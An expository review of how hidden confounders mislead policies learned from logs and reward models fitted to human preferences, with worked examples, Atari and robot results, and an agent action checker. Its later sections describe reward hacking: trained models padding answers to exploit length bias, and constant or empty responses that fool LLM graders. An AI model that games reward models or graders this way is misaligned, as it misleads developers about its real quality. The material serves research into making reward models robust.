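In both worlds, the patient is treated and has a good day on 16% of the logged days, is treated and has a bad day on another 16%, and is untreated and has a bad day on the other 68%. Always treating would give two good days in ten in the first world and eight in ten in the second. As with the lender's two worlds, more records would not show which figure is right.

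Kausik and colleagues prove that the gap between two such worlds can be 2εH, where H is the number of decisions and ε controls the strength of the confounding. In the example, H is 10 and ε is 0.3, so the gap is six days. With a suitable ε, the gap can be arbitrarily close to H, the largest value possible. Limiting Γ reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it. An ε of 0.01 requires a Γ only slightly above 1, but the gap still reaches 20 after 1,000 decisions. The best anyone can do is calculate a lower bound on the policy's value, and Kausik and colleagues provide methods for doing so.

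Hidden factors that persist over time cause a different problem. Kausik and colleagues construct a case in which the logged decisions do not depend on the hidden factor, so Γ is 1, but fitted Q-evaluation still fails. This standard method works backwards from later rewards to the value of earlier actions. Its estimate grows only with the logarithm of H, while the policy's true value grows in proportion to H. This could happen if a treatment works only when given for several days in a row, and the log contains few such runs. The proof covers only fitted Q-evaluation and methods that give an even lower estimate, so whether some other method could succeed remains open.

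A hidden factor that never changes can be easier to deal with. If some patients have an unrecorded genetic condition, it affects every step of their treatment, and a long enough record may reveal it. Kausik and colleagues sort patients into groups by how their health changes, evaluate the new policy in each group and average the results. They prove that this recovers the policy's true value if the groups differ detectably, the records are long enough and the logged decisions cover what the new policy would do. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, they hid which patients had diabetes, and their method did much better than methods that ignored the missing variable. They also hid glucose levels while sorting the patients, because these would have revealed who had diabetes.

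### Atari games with part of the screen hidden

In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) tested a worst-case method on twelve Atari video games. A skilled program called the demonstrator played each game with the whole screen visible. The learners watched it play, but the researchers masked the parts of the screen that seemed to influence its decisions. In Pong, they hid the opponent and the score. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is in a corner and can't reach it, so a learner that can't see the opponent overestimates the value of shots to the centre.

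The researchers started from a Deep Q-Network, or DQN, a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Their version, Causal DQN, estimates a lower bound on that amount instead. For an action x in a situation s, the bound is

P(x|s) × (observed reward + γ × value of the next situation) + (1 − P(x|s)) × (lowest possible reward + γ × value of the worst situation),

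where P(x|s) is how often the demonstrator chose x, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. When the demonstrator chose something else, the log doesn't show what x would have done under the hidden conditions at that moment, so the method assumes the worst. It needs no Γ.

Suppose only the immediate reward counts and the lowest possible reward is 0. An action that the demonstrator takes 90% of the time, with an average reward of 1, has a lower bound of 0.9. One that the demonstrator takes 10% of the time, with an average reward of 2, has a lower bound of 0.2. Causal DQN selects the common action because its bound is higher, whereas an ordinary DQN selects the rare one because its average is higher.

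The table below gives average scores over five training runs for five of the games, and for all twelve together.

| Game | Demonstrator | DQN trained on masked log | DQN playing with masked screen | Causal DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −9.8 | −0.6 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 752.0 | 288.8 | 7,327.2 |
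| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,316.8 | 881.8 | 1,191.6 | 1,747.6 |
| All twelve (random play = 0, demonstrator = 1) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.04 |

Causal DQN beat both ordinary DQNs in every game and the demonstrator in seven. In Gopher, where the player protects carrots from a tunnelling gopher, the demonstrator tracks the gopher while it is underground. Causal DQN can't observe the tunnel, so it waits near the centre until the gopher starts to dig its way out, which works better.

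These differences partly reflect how long the learners trained. The researchers stopped them all after a million steps, and they note that the DQN that played for itself usually began to improve after about three million. Causal DQN also favours whatever the demonstrator did often, so some of its success may come from imitating a very good player. A comparison with a plain imitator would show how much, but the main results include only forms of DQN. The researchers also point out that a player can win at Pong without seeing the opponent or the score. The method may help less when the hidden information is essential.

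### A robot that cannot sense its own joint

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies a related idea to simulated robots. The learners first learn from a log of robots with better sensors, then practise on their own. Because practice lets them correct mistakes, the method uses an upper bound on how good each situation could be, rather than a lower bound. A learner receives a small bonus when it moves to a situation where this upper bound is higher and a penalty when it moves to one where it is lower. Adjustments of this form guide exploration without changing which policy is best.

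One of the robots, Hopper, has a single leg and must hop forward without falling. With all its sensors, it scores above 3,000. When the researchers hid the angle of its thigh joint, an ordinary learner reached 1,450 and one using the causal bonus reached 2,762. A learner using bonuses from a method that assumes no hidden confounders reached 1,096, which is lower than the ordinary learner's score. The results varied widely across the five training runs, with standard deviations of 1,123 for the ordinary learner and 836 for the causal one.

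Across 18 combinations of robots and missing sensors, the causal learner averaged 1.29 times the ordinary learner's score. A learner with a memory of earlier observations, but no log, averaged 1.93 times the ordinary score, but two of the combinations account for more than half of that average. Its median was 0.89, compared with 1.09 for the causal learner. Memory helped greatly on some of the simpler robots and failed on more complex ones. A robot may be able to work out a missing angle from its recent movements, much as a long medical record can reveal an unchanging condition. When the researchers hid all of Hopper's joint and torso angles, neither approach learned to hop properly.

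### Checking a language agent's actions

Language models increasingly act through software tools, for instance by restarting a service or changing a database. An old log may show that systems ran faster after engineers added an index to a database, although the engineers chose only the databases where they expected it to help. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) describes a program that checks the causal effect of such an action before an agent carries it out. Somebody must first supply a causal graph, which says where hidden confounders may exist. CIVeX then gives one of four verdicts:

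- Execute, if the graph and data allow an estimate of the action's effect, the lower end of the estimate's confidence range is at least zero, and the cost is acceptable.
- Reject, if such an estimate is possible but the action fails either of the other tests.
- Experiment, if the data can't identify the effect but the action is cheap and reversible.
- Abstain, if the data can't identify the effect and trying the action would be too costly or impossible to undo.

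Rovai tested it on 1,890 simulated cases, 840 of which had what he calls adversarial confounding. In these, he set the hidden confounder to reverse the sign of the apparent effect, so harmful actions looked useful in the logs and useful ones looked harmful. No opponent searched for a weakness, and Rovai calls this "a *definitional* adversary, not an empirical one".

In the adversarial cases, CIVeX never approved a harmful action. It approved 39.4% of all proposed actions, out of the 54.5% that were useful, and its average utility was 2.23, compared with 2.76 for perfect decisions. PolicyGate, a simpler check that ignores the causal graph, approved harmful actions in 28.3% of cases and had a utility of −0.27. Two language models that received the same graph and a summary of the data did better than PolicyGate. Claude Opus 4.7 approved no harmful actions but was often too cautious, with a utility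 of 1.65. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 1.82 but approved harmful actions in 1.0% of cases.

Refusing every action would have given a utility of 0.99. In the adversarial cases, CIVeX's entire gain over that came from its experiments, for which the benchmark supplied data from an ideal randomised trial. A company that couldn't run such trials would be safe from the confounder only because it took no action. When confounding was moderate, PolicyGate made no errors and had a utility of 2.90, while CIVeX reached 2.29.

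Rovai says that the protection depends on a correct graph. He tested some wrong graphs by treating recorded confounders as hidden, which made CIVeX more cautious and led to no harmful actions. Omitting a real hidden confounder from the graph is more dangerous, because CIVeX would then rely on a misleading log. Rovai also lists deliberate tampering with the graph as a threat that his work doesn't address.

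### What robustness requires

A theorem in Richens and Everitt's 2024 paper *Robust agents learn causal world models* suggests why CIVeX needs either a graph or an experiment. They consider an agent that must make a decision under many changes to its environment, called distributional shifts. A shift might set one variable to the same value for everybody, as when the lender's branches stock only black pens, or alter it in some other way. Suppose that under every such shift, the agent's policy comes within a small amount δ of the best possible result. Richens and Everitt prove that somebody who knows only these policies can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect the result. If δ is zero, the model is exact, and for small δ the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ. In this sense, the agent must have learned a causal model, although the proof doesn't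 show that the model exists as a separate part of the agent.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The decision doesn't change any of the other variables that affect the result. This excludes most games and courses of treatment, where one action changes the situation for the next.
- The best decision depends on the environment. If one action were always best, an agent could succeed without learning anything about causes.
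- The shifts include all the relevant changes to individual variables, and random mixtures of these changes.
- The causal model's probabilities don't happen to cancel out exactly. The theorem therefore holds for almost all models rather than all of them.

The lender's two-column file is causally insufficient because it fits both a world where black ink causes repayment and one where it doesn't. If the branches stock only black pens and the break-even rate is 0.75, the lender should approve everyone in the first world and refuse everyone in the second. An agent trained only on the file has no basis for choosing between these policies. An agent that does well under every shift must have got the missing causal information elsewhere, such as from an experiment, a person who knows the field, or new data after the shift.

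This doesn't contradict Kallus and Zhou's guarantee, which is only that a policy will do no worse than a baseline, not that it will come close to the best possible result. Under the theorem, an agent that lacks a causal model must do badly under some shift, but an opponent can exploit this only if they can find that shift and bring it about.

### Whether anyone has exploited such a policy

No one seems to have published a demonstration of a real opponent finding and exploiting a hidden confounder in a policy learned from logs. Kallus and Zhou's adversary is a step in a calculation, and Rovai's is a setting in a simulator. Even the opponents in the Atari games follow fixed programs, so they don't learn from the players they face.

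This could plausibly happen in pricing. Liao and colleagues mention that old pricing decisions can reflect unrecorded market conditions. Suppose a shop's manager charged $12 for an item whenever a rival had run out of it, and sold 100 a day. When the rival had stock, the manager charged $10 and sold 80. If the log doesn't show the rival's stock, the higher price seems to bring in $1,200 a day and the lower one $800, so a program trained on the log will always charge $12. The rival knows its own stock, so it can keep its shelves full and charge $11. If the shop then sells only 50 a day, it takes in $600, and the rival gets many of the customers who leave.

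Pong would allow a direct test. Causal DQN won partly by hitting the ball into the corners, where the fixed opponent couldn't return it. An opponent that learned from experience might start to wait there. Researchers could train one opponent against Causal DQN and another against an equally strong player that had learned with the whole screen visible. The second player is needed for comparison because even a policy learned without hidden confounders can have ordinary weaknesses. If only the first opponent learned to win, that would be evidence that it was exploiting what the log left out.

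## Reward models trained on human ratings

Training is meant to raise a language model's score, so the model adapts to the rule that scores it, unlike the fixed opponents in the Atari games. Developers often fit that rule, called a reward model, to people's choices between pairs of answers. These choices are observational data, like the lender's old files, and the language model gets many chances to find what they leave out.

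### From choices to a score

A rater sees a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has a reward r, and that

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Developers train a neural network to estimate r by minimising

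−Σ log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)),

which is large when the network gave a low probability to the choices that raters actually made. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes nothing.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers adjust the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(new model, old model),

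where the KL divergence measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old one's. A loan applicant who responds to a scoring rule faces the same kind of problem, a score minus a cost of changing, and β sets the cost. The solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use in *Reward Bias Substitution*, is that the new model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(old probability) × e^(r/β).

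### How length earns the reward for accuracy

Suppose that raters care only about accuracy and can check it, while the reward model can measure an answer's length but not its accuracy. The hidden confounder is the writer's care, which plays the same role as financial stability in the borrower example. Half of the answers are written carefully, and of these 90% are accurate and 80% are long. Of the careless answers, 50% are accurate and 20% are long. Long answers are therefore accurate 82% of the time and short ones 58%.

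A rater comparing a long answer with a short one picks the accurate one if only one is accurate, and otherwise flips a coin. Both or neither are accurate in 55.1% of these pairs, so the long answer wins with probability

0.82 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.551 = 0.62.

The reward model learns to give long answers a lead of log(0.62/0.38) = 0.49, although no rater cared about length.

The effect of training depends on how careful the language model's own long answers are. Suppose it writes long answers half the time and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a long answer by e^4.9, or about 134, so 99% of its answers become long. If its long answers are as careful as those in the ratings, its accuracy rises from 70% to 82%. But if they are its short answers with padding, accuracy stays at 58%, while the reward model still predicts that the new answers will beat short ones 62% of the time. In that case,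 training has made the answers longer but not more careful, which is an example of causal Goodhart.

A real model can write both careful and padded answers, and the formula gives them the same boost if they are equally long. Padding can lengthen an answer without limit, unlike care, so if the score keeps rising with length, strong enough training will favour padding. The model doesn't intend this, but each training step makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the result is much the same as if an adversary had studied the rule.

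Reward models can usually judge accuracy to some extent, but this doesn't remove the problem. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which a hidden variable U raises both an answer's quality and its length. Raters respond only to quality, and their rating is 2 × quality plus noise. The reward model sees the length and an imperfect measure of quality. In a simple version, quality and length each equal U plus an independent influence of their own, the measure equals quality plus an error, and U, the two influences and the error all have a variance of 1. The best linear forecast of the rating is then

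1.2 × measured quality + 0.4 × length.

Length gets a positive weight because it is a second clue to U, so a model that pads its answers gains 0.4 for every unit of length. If the measure had no error, its weight would be 2 and length's would be 0. Without length, the forecast would still explain 67% of the variation in quality, down from 70%. The simulation's causal reward model also gives length a weight of about zero, but its designer already knew that length was the spurious feature.

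### When the people who write the prompts also rate the answers

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat a prompt and its two answers as a treatment given to the rater, and the rater's choice as the outcome. The question is then what a person would choose if somebody showed them a given prompt and pair of answers, whoever normally sees them. Recorded choices answer it under three assumptions:

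- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one this person would make on seeing these texts.
- Unconfoundedness: what people would choose is independent of which texts they get to see.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

The third assumption, taken literally, can't realistically hold for text, because almost every answer is new. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two weaker conditions. A limited set of features, such as tone or truthfulness, must account for a text's whole effect on the rater, and every combination of those features must be possible.

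The second assumption fails when people rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves. In one of their examples, medical experts ask about niche topics and also like detailed answers full of jargon. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that 10% of users are doctors, but doctors write 90% of the questions about a rare disease. Doctors prefer the technical answer 80% of the time and other people 30%. In the records, the technical answer wins

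0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75%

of the comparisons on this disease. If the developer assigned prompts to raters at random, it would win only 35%. The reward model serves the people who usually ask, and it fails the patient who has just received the diagnosis.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a similar case with a public data set in which some raters judged how helpful answers were and others judged how harmless they were. The two groups also wrote different kinds of prompts. Another team had added synthetic labels for how each group would have judged answers to the other's prompts, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the kind of prompt matched the rater's objective. They trained three reward models on 30,000 comparisons at a time. The first received the objective as an extra input. The second had a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each objective.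 The third added a penalty if its representation of the text revealed the rater's objective. The table gives the models' accuracy on new pairs where the prompt did not match the objective. Guessing would give 50%.

| Matched pairs in training | Objective as input | Separate outputs | Separate outputs and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no confounding) | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
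| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The penalty helps until the last row, where the training data contain no mismatched pairs to learn from. On matched pairs, the third model improved from 66.3% to 68.4% as confounding grew, so a developer who tested it only on data like the training data would have concluded that the most confounded version was the best. All three models were given each rater's objective. Ordinary rating data don't record it, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for their reasons or inferring the objective from other information about them.

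The researchers use "confounding" only for differences between raters. They would call a correlation between length and accuracy limited overlap, because both are features of the text and the data contain few answers that are long but inaccurate or short but accurate. In a second experiment, they scored answers for truthfulness and for following instructions, and made the preferred answer depend on both scores. They then tested the reward model on new pairs in which one answer scored higher for truthfulness and the other for following instructions. The model was right on 64.5% of these pairs when the two scores were uncorrelated in training, and on 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. The correlation in the full data set is 0.63.

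With limited overlap, enough data can separate two features, provided the reward model can detect both. In the example of the careful writers, the reward model can't detect accuracy, so accuracy is hidden from the model even though a rater can check it in the text.

### Empty answers that graders accept

Developers also use language models as graders, and these have given high scores to irrelevant answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a program that gave the same irrelevant response to all 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer. The response won 76.9% of the comparisons before the benchmark's adjustment for length and 86.5% after it, while the best verified model at the time won 57.5% after adjustment. The adjustment is meant to stop models from winning by being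 verbose, but it raised the constant response's score by almost ten percentage points because the response was short.

A hidden confounder probably did not cause this result. Zheng and colleagues attribute the successful constant response's wins to its structure, which confused the grader about what it was comparing. Constant responses that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of the time.

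A second case came to light by accident. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, were training a language model on problems with known solutions when its answers shrank to stock opening phrases. The grader had the correct solution to compare them with, and it still marked them as correct. The researchers then tried ten empty responses, including single punctuation marks, on a range of graders. These are the shares accepted on the first of their five sets of questions:

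| Grader | Average of ten responses | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Retrained 7B grader | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Zhao and colleagues trained the last grader on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 model-written solutions cut to their first sentence and labelled as wrong. The retrained grader still agreed closely with human judgments. On a second set of questions it accepted up to 2.9% of the empty responses, and a larger version accepted up to 5.1%.

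No one seems to have repeated this test on the graders of 2026, and extrapolating is risky because models differed widely in 2025. More recent work mostly measures something else. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models that use software tools exploit weaknesses in how a task is evaluated, and finds that more reinforcement learning is associated with more exploits. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning. It also warns against pooling the exploitation of learned rewards with the gaming of tests or the manipulation of a program's environment. A faulty test program can be exploitable even when no human ratings are involved.

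### Training on pairs that differ in one respect

If length and accuracy are correlated in the ratings, a developer can add pairs of answers in which they aren't. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that does this without a list of spurious features. A language model first identifies the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities while changing as little else as possible, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

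Crome also takes pairs of answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Both answers are now useless, so the correct label is a tie, and the reward model loses whenever it scores one above the other for its length or style. For a pair with a score difference of Δ, the loss is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest when Δ is zero.

The researchers compared Crome with standard training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers.

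| Base model and type of reward model | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, compares two answers directly | 81.22% | 82.54% | 87.84% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | 79.14% | 83.46% | 85.46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, compares two answers directly | 78.18% | 82.04% | 83.15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | 72.73% | 78.20% | 80.81% |

Crome was more accurate than RRM overall, and most of the gain came from questions about safety, where the first version of Crome improved from 74.70% to 87.14%. On the difficult chat questions, Crome did worse than RRM in three of these four rows. It was also only slightly less sensitive to wording. When the researchers reworded the answers or added irrelevant text without changing the meaning, Crome's accuracy fell by 19.78%, compared with 21.54% for RRM.

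According to the theory behind Crome, even a very large number of unknown spurious features adds little error, as long as those features are not effects of the causal ones. The example of the careful writers meets this condition, since care produces both length and accuracy. But completeness itself often makes an answer longer, so a rewrite that improves completeness also adds length. The tie-labelled pairs are partly meant to address this.

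### Penalties for depending on length

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids rewrites because good ones are hard to get, such as a version of a 100-length response that has length 50 but is otherwise identical. The method instead requires the reward to be statistically independent of a chosen feature, such as length. The paper acknowledges that this independence is necessary but not sufficient for the reward to ignore length.

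The condition is necessary only if the part of the text that raters care about is independent of length. This isn't true of the careful writers. A perfect reward model that gave 1 to accurate answers and 0 to others would give long answers an average of 0.82 and short ones 0.58, so a penalty for dependence on length would make its rewards less accurate. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to separate causal from non-causal factors inside the reward model and base the reward on the causal ones. This avoids the problem if the separation is correct.

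Removing one spurious feature can also make a language model exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a public reward model and subtracted 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Confidence and accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. A plausible explanation is that leaving out caveats is an easy way to shorten an answer.

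The usual tests of a reward model don't reveal this, because they use a fixed set of answers, and the trained language model writes different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed answers can distinguish a correction that works from one that shifts the problem to another feature or makes the answers worse, even if the tester knows the true quality of every fixed answer. They reviewed 30 published corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show that it worked. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward, for example by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, and then checking the result for accuracy, length, confidence and flattery. Srivastava and colleagues did part of this for Crome. When Crome and RRM each chose from 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, though GPT-4 may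 have biases of its own.

A correction can fail even on fixed data if it was fitted to a different dataset. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a length correction raised one reward model's correlation between reward and length from 0.37 to 0.44 on a benchmark outside the fitting data.

### Telling the explanations apart

A reward model can overrate long answers for reasons other than a hidden confounder. Raters may prefer longer answers, in which case the reward model predicts their choices correctly, but the developer wanted something else. Or the reward model may score ordinary answers accurately and make errors only on answers unlike any in its training data.

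Existing ratings are poor evidence of which features of an answer cause people to prefer it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) estimated how 24 features affected people's choices in 15,000 comparisons, and warned that the estimates for some correlated features may be unreliable. A correlation between length and reward doesn't prove that a reward model is biased toward length, because long answers may be better. *RATE* (2024) used rewritten answers to estimate how much a change in length alone affects the scores of several leading reward models. The effects were much smaller than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested.

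A better experiment would give the same rewritten pairs to people and to the reward model. Researchers would take ordinary answers and make a padded copy of each that says nothing new. Some copies would stay within the range of lengths in the training data, and others would go far beyond it. Raters who had not seen the answers before would choose between each original and its copy, and the reward model would score both. The explanations predict different results:

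| Explanation | Raters | Reward model, copies of ordinary length | Reward model, extreme copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounder | Don't favour the copy | Favours the copy | Probably favours the copy |
| Raters like length | Favour the copy | Favours the copy | Probably favours the copy |
| Unfamiliar input | Don't favour the copy | Doesn't favour the copy | Favours the copy |

The explanations can also be true together. In the example of the careful writers, long answers won 62% of the recorded comparisons. If raters chose the padded copy 50% of the time, the confounder would explain the whole lead. If they chose it 56% of the time, the confounder would explain about half. With 500 pairs, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points, small enough to tell these cases apart.

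The pattern in the first row of the table has another possible cause. The reward model usually starts out as a language model, and its earlier training may have biased it toward longer answers. To check this, researchers could collect new ratings for answers of randomly assigned length and train a fresh reward model on them. If the original ratings caused the bias, the new model would give length almost no weight. Researchers could also add a fact-checker's verdict on each answer to the old data. Length would then lose its weight if it was only a proxy for accuracy, but keep it if raters like length.

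*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) comes close to the first part of this experiment. It compares reward models with the majority vote of three people on answers altered in length, structure, jargon, vagueness or flattery, and finds that the models' preferences often differ from the majority's. This suggests that reward models don't merely reproduce what raters like, at least for these people and these answers. Further training on contrasting pairs reduced the difference.

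The empty responses that Zhao and colleagues tested look more like a problem of unfamiliar input than of confounding. A lone punctuation mark is not a plausible sign of a careful solution, but a stock opening phrase might be, since it usually comes before real work, so a confounder may have contributed there. The success of the retraining doesn't show which explanation is right, because 20,000 openings labelled as wrong would make such input familiar and also break any link between openings and correct solutions.

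The right remedy depends on the cause. If the problem is unfamiliar input, the developer can add examples of strange answers to the training data. If the problem is a confounder, the developer can collect ratings of answers whose lengths were assigned at random. If raters simply like long answers, neither will help, and the developer has to ask them a different question, such as which answer contains fewer errors.
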